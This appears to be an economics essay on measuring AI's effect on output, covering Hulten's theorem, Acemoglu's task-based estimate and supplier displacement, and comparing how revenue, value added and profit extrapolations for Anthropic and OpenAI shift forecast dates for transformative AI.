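Economists can also weight AI's effect by the cost of the tasks it affects, instead of by AI sales. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) does this using a version of Hulten's theorem. Baqaee and Farhi justify this approach by showing that if an improvement makes a firm's labour more productive, the right weight is the firm's wage bill rather than its sales.

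The right weight depends on which change is being measured. Suppose the baker pays staff $37 a year for paperwork, and an AI service that costs $4 cuts the time the paperwork takes by 27 per cent. This saves about $10 of staff pay. The saving depends on the $37 and would be the same if the service cost $1. The developer's $4 of sales is the right weight for a change in the developer's own efficiency, such as a new model that delivers the same service with fewer chips.

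Acemoglu's calculation has four parts, which Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarises along with a dozen other forecasts. About 20 per cent of American tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. That makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI saves an average of 27 per cent of the labour cost of each, and the final result implies that labour is about 57 per cent of the total cost:

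```
20% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.71%
```

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.71 per cent over the whole decade, or about 0.07 per cent a year. He thinks this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and he puts the gain below 0.53 per cent after allowing for harder ones. At an American GDP of about $31.5 trillion, 0.71 per cent is worth $224 billion a year. Even this sceptical estimate rests on labour costs of about $830 billion, which is more than the $200 billion of AI sales.

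Much of the disagreement with Acemoglu is about the numbers in the formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his result. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports, based on the company's own users' conversations, that Claude speeds up tasks by about 80 per cent, and estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later cut its growth estimate by about half after finding that Claude often fails at longer tasks.

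*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) traces the difference between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates to one input, how much AI speeds up work. Both find that AI can help with tasks that account for 18 to 20 per cent of wages. But Acemoglu's figures come from experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's later data imply that people work 9 to 12 times as fast.

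Some of that difference is probably real progress, since the experiments used much older models, but bias also contributes. People use Claude for tasks where they expect it to help, and Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without it. As Adhikari points out, nobody has run a large randomised trial of current models across the full range of tasks, so the size of the bias is unknown.

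Acemoglu's calculation multiplies by the fraction of time saved, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the theorem uses the logarithm of the speedup. For a task done ten times as fast, the fraction is 0.9 and the logarithm is 2.3. Using the fraction makes little difference for the speedups in his experiments, but would understate the effect of very large ones.

The main reply to Acemoglu is that his formula leaves out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that AI could double productivity growth just by letting more fields of research make progress with computing power. Faster research would improve many products in which AI plays no direct part, and these improvements could not be predicted from the cost of today's automated tasks or from AI's sales. This is a good objection, but it shows only that his estimate is incomplete and does not establish how large the missing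 effects are.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment data instead of task estimates. They calculate that AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive to justify what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are spending on equipment. That increase alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Two further jumps of the same size would bring the total to 58 points.

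The result depends on managers being right about their investments, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, and also on the size of the AI sector. They infer that size from the five companies' total investment in 2022, which included warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and arrive at about $870 billion of annual output before the jump. If that output were $200 billion instead, the same jump would add only about 1 percentage point to American GDP. The disagreement over how to measure the AI sector therefore affects their forecast as much as it affects one based on revenue.

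### When AI replaces another supplier

Hulten's theorem gives the effect of improvements in an existing industry, but not how much of that industry's revenue adds to output in the first place. Some AI sales replace another supplier's sales.

For example, a publisher pays a translation agency $100 a year and then switches to an AI service of equal quality. The publisher's books still sell for the same amount. Total output changes only because the translators can now do other work and the AI service uses resources that other firms could have used. In the table, the agency's only cost is its translators' pay, and resources are worth what they cost.

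| Price of the AI service, $ | Cost of supplying it, $ | Change in GDP if the translators' new work is worth $100 | Change in GDP if it is worth $50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 40 | +60 | +10 |
| 95 | 95 | +5 | −45 |
| 100 | 40 | +60 | +10 |

When AI is cheap and priced at cost, it brings in $40 of revenue and adds $60 to GDP. When it is barely cheaper than the translators, it brings in $95 but adds only $5. In the last row, the developer charges as much as the agency did, so revenue is two and a half times as high as in the first row. Output is the same, and the developer keeps the whole $60 gain as profit.

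The last column shows how much the change in GDP depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If their new jobs are worth half as much as their old ones, the service that costs $95 reduces GDP by $45, even though its sales make the AI industry look larger. If they find no work, GDP falls in every row. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that everyone who leaves one job finds another of equal value.

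Displacement can also happen without a change in productivity. If a company moves $100 from conventional software to an AI product that costs as much to supply and is just as useful, AI revenue rises by $100 and output stays the same. Baqaee and Farhi confirm that a shift in what customers want has no first-order effect on total output. A customer's switch from OpenAI to Anthropic likewise has no first-order effect on total output, although it raises Anthropic's run rate.

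AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as reading every customer complaint a company receives. Sales of AI for this work don't replace another supplier's sales, and the work can be worth far more to customers than its price. No published accounts separate these new uses from those that replace other suppliers, so there is no fixed multiplier for converting AI revenue into its effect on GDP.

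### Share of income and weight of a gain

Anthropic's value added for 2026 is roughly $9 billion to $11 billion, with training treated as a running cost, and its revenue is $53 billion to $55 billion. If Anthropic delivered 10 per cent more from the same staff, compute and other purchases, then by the theorem world output would rise by about $5.4 billion a year, which is 10 per cent of its revenue but about half its value added.

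The AI sector's value added measures how much of the economy's income the sector earns, while its sales measure how much total output rises when the sector becomes slightly more productive.

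## What date each measure gives for the same threshold

To estimate from revenue when AI will become transformative, a forecaster needs AI's current revenue, its growth rate and the level of revenue that would count as transformative. Value added and profit are lower than revenue, so measuring either against the same threshold gives a later date. The delay is between a month and two years if revenue triples every year. If growth slows before AI reaches the threshold, the delay can be a decade or more.

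### What forecasters have extrapolated

A rough calculation that circulated among AI forecasters in 2025 used revenue to estimate when AI would add the equivalent of 20 per cent of American GDP. AI companies were on course for about $20 billion of revenue that year, perhaps half of it from the United States, and revenue had roughly tripled each year. The calculation assumed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as AI companies earn, because customers keep most of the benefit. American revenue would therefore have to reach $600 billion for AI to add about $6 trillion, or 20 per cent of GDP. If it tripled each year, it would grow from $10 billion to $600 billion in 3.7 years, reaching the threshold by the first half of 2029. The forecaster gave only about a 35 per cent chance that revenue would keep up that pace.

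Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, extrapolated Nvidia's revenue instead, because the company reports every quarter and sells chips to the whole industry. His threshold was the total pay worldwide for work that people can do remotely. Such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which makes up a quarter of the world economy. Multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil lowered to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer remote jobs. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years if its growth never slowed. Erdil expected it to slow, and his median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years.

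You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue keeps tripling, it will match the current world economy in about six years. On the same trend, it will match the world economy's annual growth in less than four.

A more aggressive argument from early 2026 uses only Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion. If this growth continued, and the leading developer earns between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives, AGI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

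The table recalculates all four with threefold growth. The first three rows start from the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned at an annual rate in August 2026, half of it from the United States. The last row starts from Anthropic's $81 billion in October.

| Threshold, revenue per year | Original extrapolation | Original date | Date from 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion from American customers | AI companies' revenue | First half of 2029 | Late 2028 |
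| $20 trillion, the pay for remote work | Nvidia's revenue | 2032 to 2033 | Mid-2031 |
| $120 trillion, the world economy | Frontier AI revenue | About 2032 | Early 2033 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion at one developer | Anthropic's revenue | End of 2026 to end of 2028 | Early 2027 to early 2031 |

The first three rows use the same starting revenue and growth rate, so their dates differ by more than four years only because their thresholds differ. If half of revenue is American, $600 billion in the United States means $1.2 trillion worldwide, or 1% of the world economy.

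Forecasters also disagree about whose revenue to extrapolate. When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considered far too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had tripled in 2024. Companies that sell AI to end users are probably the better guide, because Nvidia's customers buy chips for demand they expect in later years. A chip company's revenue can therefore rise before anyone has paid for the AI, and fall while AI sales are still growing.

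### High revenue without general intelligence

Most of these thresholds use revenue as a sign of what AI can do, on the reasoning that customers would not together pay a developer a tenth of world GDP unless its models could do most kinds of work.

The bottom of the range, $100 billion, is weak evidence of AGI on its own, because companies that haven't built AGI already exceed it. Toyota's annual revenue is about $330 billion and Walmart's is about $700 billion. Walmart is the weaker example because its revenue comes largely from goods it resells, so its gross output is much smaller.

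A more serious objection is that AI only slightly better than today's could earn trillions of dollars if it had ten years to spread through the economy. The trillion-dollar prediction by You and Bye allows for models that stop improving in 2027. One reply is to add a deadline to the threshold. A developer that reached $10 trillion by 2029 would have had too little time to sell today's abilities to every industry, so its models would almost certainly have improved a great deal.

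Some critics call the argument circular. If only AGI could earn $10 trillion, a forecast of $10 trillion in revenue already assumes AGI. This is a fair criticism of the upper part of the trend line. The revenue developers have already earned is still evidence of how quickly AI is becoming more useful, though it can't show that the improvement will continue.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that cautious forecasters should give trends in revenue and test scores more weight than a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In a May 2026 reply, Yarrow Bouchard points out that the revenue growth also fits an investment bubble, or narrow AI products that are useful but won't lead to AGI. Anthropic's accounts have since weakened the bubble explanation, because they show thousands of large paying customers. The accounts don't help distinguish narrow AI from early AGI, since customers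 would pay for either.

Revenue and model capability also diverged in the autumn of 2026. Parekh reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models tied on Epoch AI's capability index in late November, although Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was still approaching about $70 billion.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) added revenue to the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They used it as one way to estimate how much computing an "automated coder" would need, meaning AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. They preferred another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

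In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. They predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They moved the date because METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI itself. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, so a forecaster who followed only revenue would have moved the date later.

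### How fast revenue is growing

You and Bye combine OpenAI and Anthropic so that a customer's switch from one to the other doesn't look like growth in AI.

| Date | Combined run rate, $ billion | Annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5-fold |

The acceleration has two possible explanations. Coding agents may have become good enough for everyday use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which would produce a single burst of growth. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open new markets, so that a new burst begins before the last one ends.

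The later figures are lower but still high. Nolan reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. Four quarters of 47 per cent growth would multiply quarterly revenue by 4.7 in a year.

Extrapolating from shorter periods gives dates three years apart. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, a pace that would multiply it by 1.7 in a year. In October it rose to $81 billion, which would multiply it by 4.9 in a year. Starting from October's level, the run rate would reach $1 trillion in mid-2031 at the slower pace and in mid-2028 at the faster one. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

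KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion at the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion in September. Earlier reports gave about $70 billion for September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure came from an attempt to count partner sales the way Anthropic does.

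*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. If that forecast uses OpenAI's usual method, it implies 40 per cent growth in about three months. A forecaster who compared it with the earlier $70 billion would see no growth.

Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much growth is sustainable, because a developer's revenue is its compute multiplied by what it earns from each unit. Erdil found that AI revenue per unit of compute stayed flat from the launch of ChatGPT until early 2025, at roughly $10,000 a year for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip.

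Anthropic has since broken that pattern. Between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, its compute expense a little more than tripled and its revenue per dollar of compute rose 2.5-fold. But that ratio has begun to fall, and competition makes another rise that large difficult. If the ratio stays constant and compute expense triples every year, revenue will triple too. Threefold growth a year is therefore a reasonable assumption for the next few years, with twofold growth as a slower alternative.

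### The delay from using a smaller measure

Suppose revenue is *k* times as large as another measure, and both grow *g*-fold a year. When revenue reaches the threshold, the other measure still has to grow *k*-fold. That takes

```
delay in years = ln k / ln g
```

The formula doesn't include current revenue or the threshold, so the delay is the same for a threshold of $1 trillion as for one of $20 trillion. This holds only if growth is constant. The last column below uses Erdil's middle forecast for AI revenue, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. It starts with Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion and tripling each year, and uses a threshold of $1 trillion.

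| Revenue divided by the other measure (*k*) | Delay at threefold growth, years | Delay at twofold growth, years | Delay if growth slows, years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.36 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 14.6 |

In the slowing case, revenue takes 4.7 years to reach $1 trillion and is then growing by only about 35 per cent a year. A measure that still has to double then will take more than two further years to reach the threshold. This delay depends on growth near the threshold, so the choice of measure may matter more than it appears to at today's rapid growth rate.

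The revenue forecast also depends heavily on whether growth slows. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would grow from $105 billion to Erdil's $20 trillion in just under five years if it kept tripling every year, and in about 25 years if growth slowed as he expects.

A *k* of 1.36 is the ratio of gross to net revenue in April's booking dispute, $30 billion to $22 billion. OpenAI's September figures of $70 billion and $50 billion give a ratio of 1.4. The difference between gross and net is probably much smaller for Anthropic. KSL cites a Reuters analysis in which cloud partners received about 16 per cent of sales made through them, and those sales were half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The partners therefore received about 8 per cent of all revenue, so *k* is about 1.09 and the delay at threefold growth is only one month.

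The ratio of 2.3 is Anthropic's revenue divided by its revenue minus compute expense for the first nine months of 2026. The ratio was 2.2 in the first half, based on EconoTimes' figures, and 2.4 in the third quarter.

If AI adds ten times its revenue to GDP and that revenue triples each year, the gain in GDP reaches any dollar threshold 2.1 years before revenue does.

### Dates for $1 trillion a year

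The next table starts from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Each row keeps the threshold at $1 trillion a year and assumes that the ratio from January to September 2026 stays constant. The table lists months to show the gaps between measures, since no forecast of this kind is accurate to a month.

| Measure for Anthropic | January to September 2026, $ billion | *k* | Date at threefold growth | Date at twofold growth |
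|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Gross revenue | 33.2 | 1 | February 2029 | June 2030 |
| Revenue after cloud partners' share | 30.5 | 1.09 | March 2029 | July 2030 |
| Value added, training as an investment | 14 to 21 | 1.6 to 2.4 | July to November 2029 | February to September 2031 |
| Revenue minus compute | 14.4 | 2.3 | November 2029 | August 2031 |
| Value added, training as a running cost | 5.6 to 6.6 | 5.0 to 5.9 | August to September 2030 | October 2032 to January 2033 |
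| Operating cash flow | 6.6 | 5.0 | August 2030 | October 2032 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 4.1 | 8.1 | January 2031 | June 2033 |
| Operating profit | −1.3 | None | None | None |

All the dates fall within two years of one another at threefold growth, but they span three years at twofold growth. At threefold growth, the treatment of training alone shifts the date by nine to 14 months, so two forecasters who both use value added can disagree about as much as two who use different measures.

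Measures of the whole industry start higher and reach $1 trillion sooner. At threefold annual growth, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach it in September 2028, and Exponential View's deduplicated revenue, which was running at $175 billion a year in June 2026, would reach it in early 2028. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which includes computing that companies use in-house, was $251 billion in 2025. At that year's growth rate of about 145 per cent, it would pass an annual rate of $1 trillion around the start of 2027. The date for "$1 trillion for AI" therefore varies by about four years, depending on the measure and the companies included.

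### When the ratio changes

Operating profit has no date in the table because a negative number has no logarithm, and a loss that triples every year never becomes a profit. Using only profitable quarters doesn't solve the problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 12 times its operating profit, so profit would reach the threshold about 2.3 years after revenue if both tripled every year. One quarter later, the profit had become a loss and the delay could no longer be calculated.

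It is better to forecast revenue and the profit margin separately. If Anthropic eventually keeps 20 per cent of revenue as operating profit, it needs $5 trillion of revenue to earn $1 trillion. If revenue triples each year, profit would then reach $1 trillion 1.5 years after revenue does. At a 5 per cent margin, the delay is 2.7 years. These delays depend on the margin when profit reaches $1 trillion, so this year's loss does not affect them.

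Value added has the same problem in a milder form. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's value added, with training counted as a running cost, grew at an annualized rate of about twofold, compared with about 4.6-fold for revenue. If both continued at those rates, revenue would reach $1 trillion 1.8 years after the third quarter, and value added would reach it after 6.2 years. The formula that assumes a constant ratio would give a gap of only 1.1 years.

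Neither gap is reliable, because the growth of value added is based on two rough estimates and a quarter with expensive short-term compute. But a measure that subtracts large costs from revenue can grow much faster or much slower than revenue for years.

Buying computers instead of renting them would push the ratio in the opposite direction. A complete switch would more than triple Anthropic's value added, which would then reach $1 trillion about 14 months sooner if it triples every year.

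### Shares of GDP

Many thresholds are percentages of the economy rather than dollar amounts. *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* predicts that if Anthropic and OpenAI reach $100 billion of revenue, roughly 1 per cent of GDP will come from AI by the end of 2026. With American GDP at about $31.5 trillion, $100 billion is 0.3 per cent, and $100 billion for each company would be 0.6 per cent. The 1 per cent figure must therefore include other AI companies or be rounded up generously.

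Business Engineer puts generative AI revenue at 0.42 per cent of American GDP and compares this with 9.4 per cent for the information technology sector. An industry's official share of GDP is based on value added, so the comparison probably sets revenue against value added. Some of the AI revenue also comes from customers abroad.

A proper comparison divides revenue by gross output, or value added by GDP. American gross output is roughly 1.8 times GDP. A 10 per cent threshold therefore requires AI revenue of $3.2 trillion if revenue is divided by GDP, and $5.7 trillion if it is divided by gross output. Using gross output instead of GDP delays the date by about six months if AI revenue triples each year, and by about ten months if it doubles.

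For value added, the size of the correction depends on which companies the forecaster includes. A developer that rents its computers may have value added equal to a fifth of its revenue, so dividing its revenue by GDP makes its share look five times too large. The hypothetical developer had $100 of revenue, and together with its host it had $75 of value added, or $120 if training counts as an investment. Their combined value added would reach 10 per cent of GDP about three months after the developer's revenue did, or about two months before it if training counts as an investment.

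Dividing developers' revenue by GDP is therefore wrong in principle but can give nearly the right date for the AI sector. The errors partly cancel because revenue includes payments to hosts, and the sector's value added includes the hosts' income. The approximation gets worse if hosts buy more of their inputs from other industries, or if developers spend much more or less on training than the hypothetical developer does.

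AI revenue that starts at $105 billion and triples each year reaches $120 trillion, the current size of the world economy, in 6.4 years. But GDP also grows, and if it grows by 5 per cent a year in dollars, AI revenue takes 6.7 years to match it.

### Whether AI adds ten times its revenue

Forecasting AI's effect on GDP, rather than the AI sector's share of it, requires estimating how much AI adds to GDP for each dollar of sales. The 2025 calculation assumed ten dollars, though its proponent accepted that the figure might be closer to three or five. If sales triple each year, lowering the figure from ten dollars to five delays the threshold date by about seven months. Lowering it to three delays the date by about a year, and lowering it to one delays it by 2.1 years.

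Recent GDP figures allow a rough test of a multiplier of ten. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose by $75 billion between January and August 2026. If half of that came from American customers and AI added ten times that half to American GDP, GDP rose by $375 billion. This is about 1.2 per cent of GDP in eight months, or nearly two percentage points a year. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 4.3 per cent in the third. A multiplier of ten is therefore possible, but it would leave very little second-quarter growth for the rest of the economy. Some benefits of AI don't appear in GDP, so the multiplier could be right for welfare but too high for measured output.

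A large multiplier is also hard to reconcile with fast revenue growth. In the earlier calculation of a tenfold rise in AI productivity, the gain in output was nine times AI's later sales only when those sales had shrunk, and it was smaller than sales when they had grown. That calculation covers only cheaper versions of existing AI, and new abilities could have a higher multiplier. But a multiplier of ten may not hold until revenue reaches $600 billion, because as sales grow, more of them are likely to replace spending on workers or other products.

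At threefold annual growth, two-thirds of the total effect would also arrive in the final year. If AI added 20 per cent to GDP by the end of 2028, it would have added only about 7 per cent by the end of 2027, with the other 13 points coming during 2028. GDP would provide clear evidence for or against this forecast, but little advance warning.

### Which question each threshold answers

Value added is the natural choice for a threshold about AI's share of the economy, because a 10 per cent share means the same for AI as for any other industry. The threshold should cover developers and hosts together, so it doesn't jump whenever a developer buys its own chips. The main drawback is that companies don't publish their value added, and official figures for AI are only starting to appear.

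Gross revenue is more suitable when the threshold concerns how AI benefits the people and firms that use it, because AI sales divided by GDP give the weight of a small improvement in AI in the overall economy. Revenue figures are also available within weeks of a quarter's end. They are less suitable for judging the total benefit after several years of progress.

Some forecasters care about revenue because it pays for the next models. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and so for better AI. Operating profit is a poor measure of this loop because it has already subtracted the compute. A closer measure is the cash a developer has left after all its other costs. Adding Anthropic's operating cash flow of $6.6 billion to its compute expense of $18.8 billion gives about $25 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or 77 per cent of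 revenue. (The figure is approximate, because the company may pay for compute in a different quarter from the one in which it books the expense.)

At threefold growth, Anthropic would reach $1 trillion a year on this measure only about three months after its gross revenue did. Investors' money can also pay for compute, so a threshold for the loop should count it separately from customers' money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion.

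Profit is most useful for a threshold about the concentration of gains, because it belongs to a company's owners, while wages and payments to suppliers spread revenue across many people. According to Business Engineer, American corporate profits are 32 times generative AI revenue, or about $4.2 trillion a year. If a few developers together made $1 trillion of profit a year, that would be equal to about a quarter of that total and could give their owners considerable economic and political power. Microsoft and OpenAI's old $100 billion clause similarly used profit to settle what investors would receive.

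A profit threshold has to include suppliers, because AI's profits have so far gone mostly to them. If the threshold for concentrated gains were $100 billion a year in profit and covered chip companies, Nvidia alone would have crossed it in 2025, with about $120 billion of operating income in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic together still had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.
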